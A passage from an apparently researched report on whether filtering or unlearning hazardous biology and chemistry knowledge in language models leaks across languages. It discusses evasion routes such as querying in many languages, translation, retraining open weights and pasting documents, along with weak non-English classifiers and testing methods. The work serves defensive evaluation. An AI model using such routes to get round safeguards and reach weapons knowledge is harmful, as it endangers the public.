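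Incomplete knowledge may hinder novices. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A model that had lost most of its virology knowledge but kept scattered pieces from Russian documents would probably make more of these errors. But a strong model might work out a missing step from general biology, which neither filtering nor unlearning aims to remove.

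How much help from a model would matter is a separate judgement. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* linked a hypothetical fivefold improvement in a future trial to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is well above the top of the range for mid-2025 models. No trial has measured how much a model helps, in any language, after a developer has removed its hazardous knowledge in English.

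### Why English is not the easy way in

Weaknesses in other languages matter more when a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model than when the model only refuses to share it. If people can already get round the refusals in English, a weakness in Swahili adds little, which is a common objection to research on safeguards in other languages. But if the removal worked, an English question gets a wrong answer however the user phrases it, and any remaining knowledge would be found through other languages.

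The reply is somewhat stronger when the knowledge was only shallowly removed in English. Doshi and Stickland restored hazardous biology knowledge in unlearned models by training them further on harmless data. Someone who could do that to an open-weight model would not need another language. Leakage therefore matters most for models whose hazardous knowledge is hard to restore in English. The best candidates so far are the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which withstood 10,000 steps of retraining. Searches found no test of leakage in such a model trained on several languages.

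### Reaching the knowledge through translation

An English speaker doesn't need to know Russian to use what a model learned from Russian text, because the model can translate both the question and the answer. Xiang and colleagues found that a model can sometimes state a fact better in the language in which it learned it, so an English question might work if the user asks for the answer in Russian. Reasoning models might switch languages without the user asking.

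Someone seeking hazardous information doesn't need to know in which language the model can still provide it, because a program could ask the same question in 30 languages. But the translated answer has to be correct. A small error in a quantity or technical name could ruin an experiment, and smaller open-weight models often write poorly in languages with little training text. A beginner would also struggle to tell which of several conflicting answers to trust.

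People also tend to get less out of models than the models can provide. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, novices with models scored 28 percent, according to the Hindustan Times, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Part of that gap is due to the latest models being better than the ones the novices used. Still, if people miss much of what a model can offer in English, they will probably miss at least as much when using a second language.

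### Supplying the documents instead

A stronger objection is that a person can paste a document into the prompt. Doing so let O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models perform nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The document's language may not matter much, since Gemini 2.0 Flash could read an article in one language and answer in another. Anyone with a Russian paper could have a capable model explain it in English, even if the developer had filtered all hazardous text in every language from the training data.

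Leaked knowledge then saves the person only the work of finding the document, though that work can be considerable. A novice may not know that a paper exists or what to search for, especially in an unfamiliar language. O'Brien and colleagues also think finding good material is the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. A model that already knows what the Russian papers contain would remove this obstacle for English speakers.

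Agents, models that can use software and act over many steps, weaken this defence. An agent with web access can search in many languages and read what it finds. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that other interventions hold up better against powerful coding agents than data filtering or refusals do, though it still recommends using all of them in layers.

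Cross-lingual leakage can undo no more protection than removing the knowledge provided. If pasted documents or web searches already make up for most of the missing knowledge, filtering adds little protection in English, and a gap in Arabic matters little. The more protection filtering provides, the more the gap matters. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may preserve some protection when users paste in documents.

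### Hosted and open-weight models

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes model-level safeguards, which change the model's parameters and behaviour, from system-level safeguards, which operate outside it. How much a language gap matters depends on which safeguards are in place.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | One barrier among several | May be the main barrier |
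| Refusal training | Stays in the model | Users can train it away |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The developer runs them on every conversation | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot a pattern and close an account | None |
| Repair after someone finds a language gap | The developer can update a classifier | Copies that people have already downloaded don't change |

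Some developers rely little on keeping hazardous knowledge out of their hosted models, as Anthropic's recent releases show. Anthropic labels capabilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons CB-1, and those related to making new ones CB-2. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons.

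Anthropic therefore assumes that these models contain the knowledge, in English and in other languages. For these models, whether refusals and classifiers work equally well in every language matters far more than whether unlearning or filtering leaks across languages.

With an open-weight model, the user controls the refusals and classifiers, so the removal of hazardous knowledge may be the developer's only barrier that remains after release. If hazardous biology survives in Russian, users can look for it without anyone noticing, and the developer can't withdraw the copies they have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filter for open-weight models. Unlearning does worst in this setting because users can retrain the model, and a filter's recall in each language matters most here.

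Most open-weight developers could argue that attackers can usually find other models. An attacker gains little from a gap in one filtered model if another developer has released an unfiltered model of similar ability. This makes any single model's gaps less worrying, but it equally weakens the case for filtering that model unless other developers also filter.

### How well other safeguards work outside English

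For hosted models, the last premise depends on refusals and classifiers, and the evidence on them comes mostly from general harms. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they cover only a few languages with plenty of training text. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English. Government testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, and the weakest results were for resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

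Classifiers for online abuse do worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five open systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, could separate harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. The systems fell short of a native speaker in 51 of 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

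Whether a message is abusive often depends on tone and context, while a request about a pathogen usually contains technical terms. Hazardous biology may therefore be easier to classify, and the abuse results probably overstate how poorly a classifier for it would perform. Training on a few more languages should also narrow the gap, as it did for Joshi and colleagues' guard.

In mid-2025, safeguards on hosted models let through a lot of information relevant to misuse, even in English. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants in the computer-based trial said they had little difficulty getting it. Safeguards have changed since. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tracks how models respond to biology requests, and the scores shift from day to day. A good result in Arabic may therefore not hold a month later, though developers can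 also fix weaknesses quickly.

Another advantage of hosted models is that developers can examine patterns across an account's requests as well as single requests. Someone who asks the same dangerous question in many languages creates an unusual pattern. Searches found no published evidence on whether developers look for it.

### What developers test in other languages

Published tests in other languages cover related subjects. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes translating thousands of requests for help with serious crimes from English into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and measuring how often the model complied, both with plain requests and with attempts to get round its refusals. The requests covered crimes against people, property and society in general, so the result isn't specific to chemical or biological weapons.

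*Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports how OpenAI's open safety classifier performed on MMLU, a broad academic exam, translated into 14 languages. The classifier did about as well as the models it came from. OpenAI cautions that this shows performance in chat and doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content under a policy. A classifier could answer history questions well in Arabic and still miss a dangerous request in that language.

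In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that evaluations and public benchmarks for chemical, biological and advanced cyber risks were especially concentrated in English. Multilingual safety benchmarks mostly cover 10 to 20 languages and focus on subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety. Searches found no results by language for any chemical or biological safeguard, although the long system cards that developers publish with new models may contain some.

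The forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If a product gives a dangerous answer in Hindi, the fault could be in the model's refusals, the classifier or both, and the fixes differ. For unlearning and filtering, the relevant test is the one of the model, with refusals and classifiers bypassed, because a refusal could hide knowledge that the developer believes it removed.

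It also recommends measuring a model's help against what people could find without it in the same language. In an invented example, 20 percent of novices complete a task with only the English internet and 24 percent with a model. In another language, 6 percent complete it with only the internet and 18 percent with a model. The model multiplies success by 1.2 in English and by 3 in the other language, even though fewer people succeed there. But someone who can translate English pages already has a 20 percent chance, so the model's help in the second language adds nothing for them. The right comparison depends on which person the developer is worried about. Searches found no such measurement for real languages.

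### Chemistry is a separate question

Most of the research covers biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology, Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry, and WMDP has about a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology. Anthropic's filtering experiment covered chemical weapons, but its main result is a single score on weapons questions. The layer-based method MUTE removed chemistry knowledge in several languages, but only high-school chemistry that the models had just learned.

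Tests of real danger also focus more on biology than chemistry. The threat models in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4 (CBRN evaluations)* (2025) focused on biological risks, and the evaluations included virology tasks, the acquisition of biological weapons and the screening of DNA orders. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment was a May 2026 biology task on designing RNA sequences. The two trials with novices were about biology too. There is therefore less public evidence to support a claim that a model gives little help with chemical weapons than to support the same claim about biology.

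Results on leakage in biology may not apply to chemistry. Almost all indexed papers in the natural sciences are in English, a higher share than in biomedicine, which suggests that filters would miss fewer non-English research papers in chemistry. Chemical formulas look the same in most languages, so a word list that includes them would also catch Russian texts that contain them. These shared tokens could also help a model use what it learned in Russian to answer an English question.

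Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove in chemistry because manufacturers use many chemicals that could also go into weapons, and textbooks in many languages teach the reactions. A filter strict enough to catch the dangerous documents would probably also delete a lot of ordinary chemistry, and one built on English examples would separate dangerous from harmless material differently in each language. No published test shows how large that effect would be.

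Knowledge may also be a smaller part of the barrier in chemistry than in biology. A chemical agent doesn't multiply as a virus does, so the harm depends on how much someone can make, and states control many of the precursors under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. If materials are the main obstacle, leaked knowledge adds less risk. This is a reason to measure chemical risks separately, and a low score on biology questions gives no information about them.

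### What "lacks the knowledge" would have to mean

Developers rarely claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Anthropic, for example, judged with some uncertainty that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons. A developer that filters its training text may want to claim that its model lacks this knowledge, especially when it releases open weights, but a low score on WMDP in English would not support that claim.

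A claim that hazardous knowledge has been removed would have to name the subjects and languages it covers, and the developer would need to test the model with refusals and classifiers turned off. The developer would also need to test a version of the model without the removal in each language, because a low score means little if that version does badly too.

Scores near chance in every language can still hide a good deal. Take a test with 868 four-option questions, the size of one of O'Brien and colleagues' cleaner subsets, and a model that scores exactly 25 percent in each of ten languages. With that many questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of:

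score = 25% + 75% × k

With a margin of 3 points, k could therefore be about 4 percent, or 33 questions. If the model could answer the same 33 without guessing in every language, little would have leaked, but if it could answer a different 33 in each, someone who tried all ten languages could get about 330 answers, or 38 percent of the test. A developer who has only the average score for each language can't tell which case applies.

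Counting a question as known if the model answers it correctly in any language would instead overstate what the model knows. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question in ten languages has a 94 percent chance of getting it right at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). The developer could ask each question five times in each language, shuffling the options each time, and count only questions that the model gets right all five times in at least one language. Random guessing would pass that test about 1 percent of the time. Shuffling wouldn't stop a model from benefiting from a habit such as picking the longest option, so the developer would also have to use questions on which such habits don't help.

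Small test sets also make comparisons between languages less reliable. Sabadin and colleagues showed that random error makes some languages look better served than others, so the measured gap between the best and worst is too large even when a system serves all of them equally well. A leak that appears in one language out of 30 may be noise, so the developer should repeat the test with new questions before drawing a conclusion.

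A Russian translation of WMDP still tests only what the benchmark's English-speaking experts thought to ask, so it can't detect a method that the model learned from Russian text if no question mentions it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends having native speakers write questions from scratch, partly because translation can shift the meaning. The developer should also let the model answer in a different language from the question.

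The developer of an open-weight model would need to add a relearning test in the languages where leakage seems most likely. Hazardous Russian text that a filter missed might be too sparse to show up in the model's answers, but it could make it easier for someone to retrain the model to provide hazardous information. A fair test would compare the model with one trained without that text, which usually only the developer can afford to train.

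Such tests are difficult to run safely. Each needs people who are both fluent in the language and expert in the subject, and few people are both. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous test material could leak through translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms, and that export controls may limit who can see it. It suggests working with government AI safety institutes because they can bring together native-speaking experts and keep the material on secure systems.
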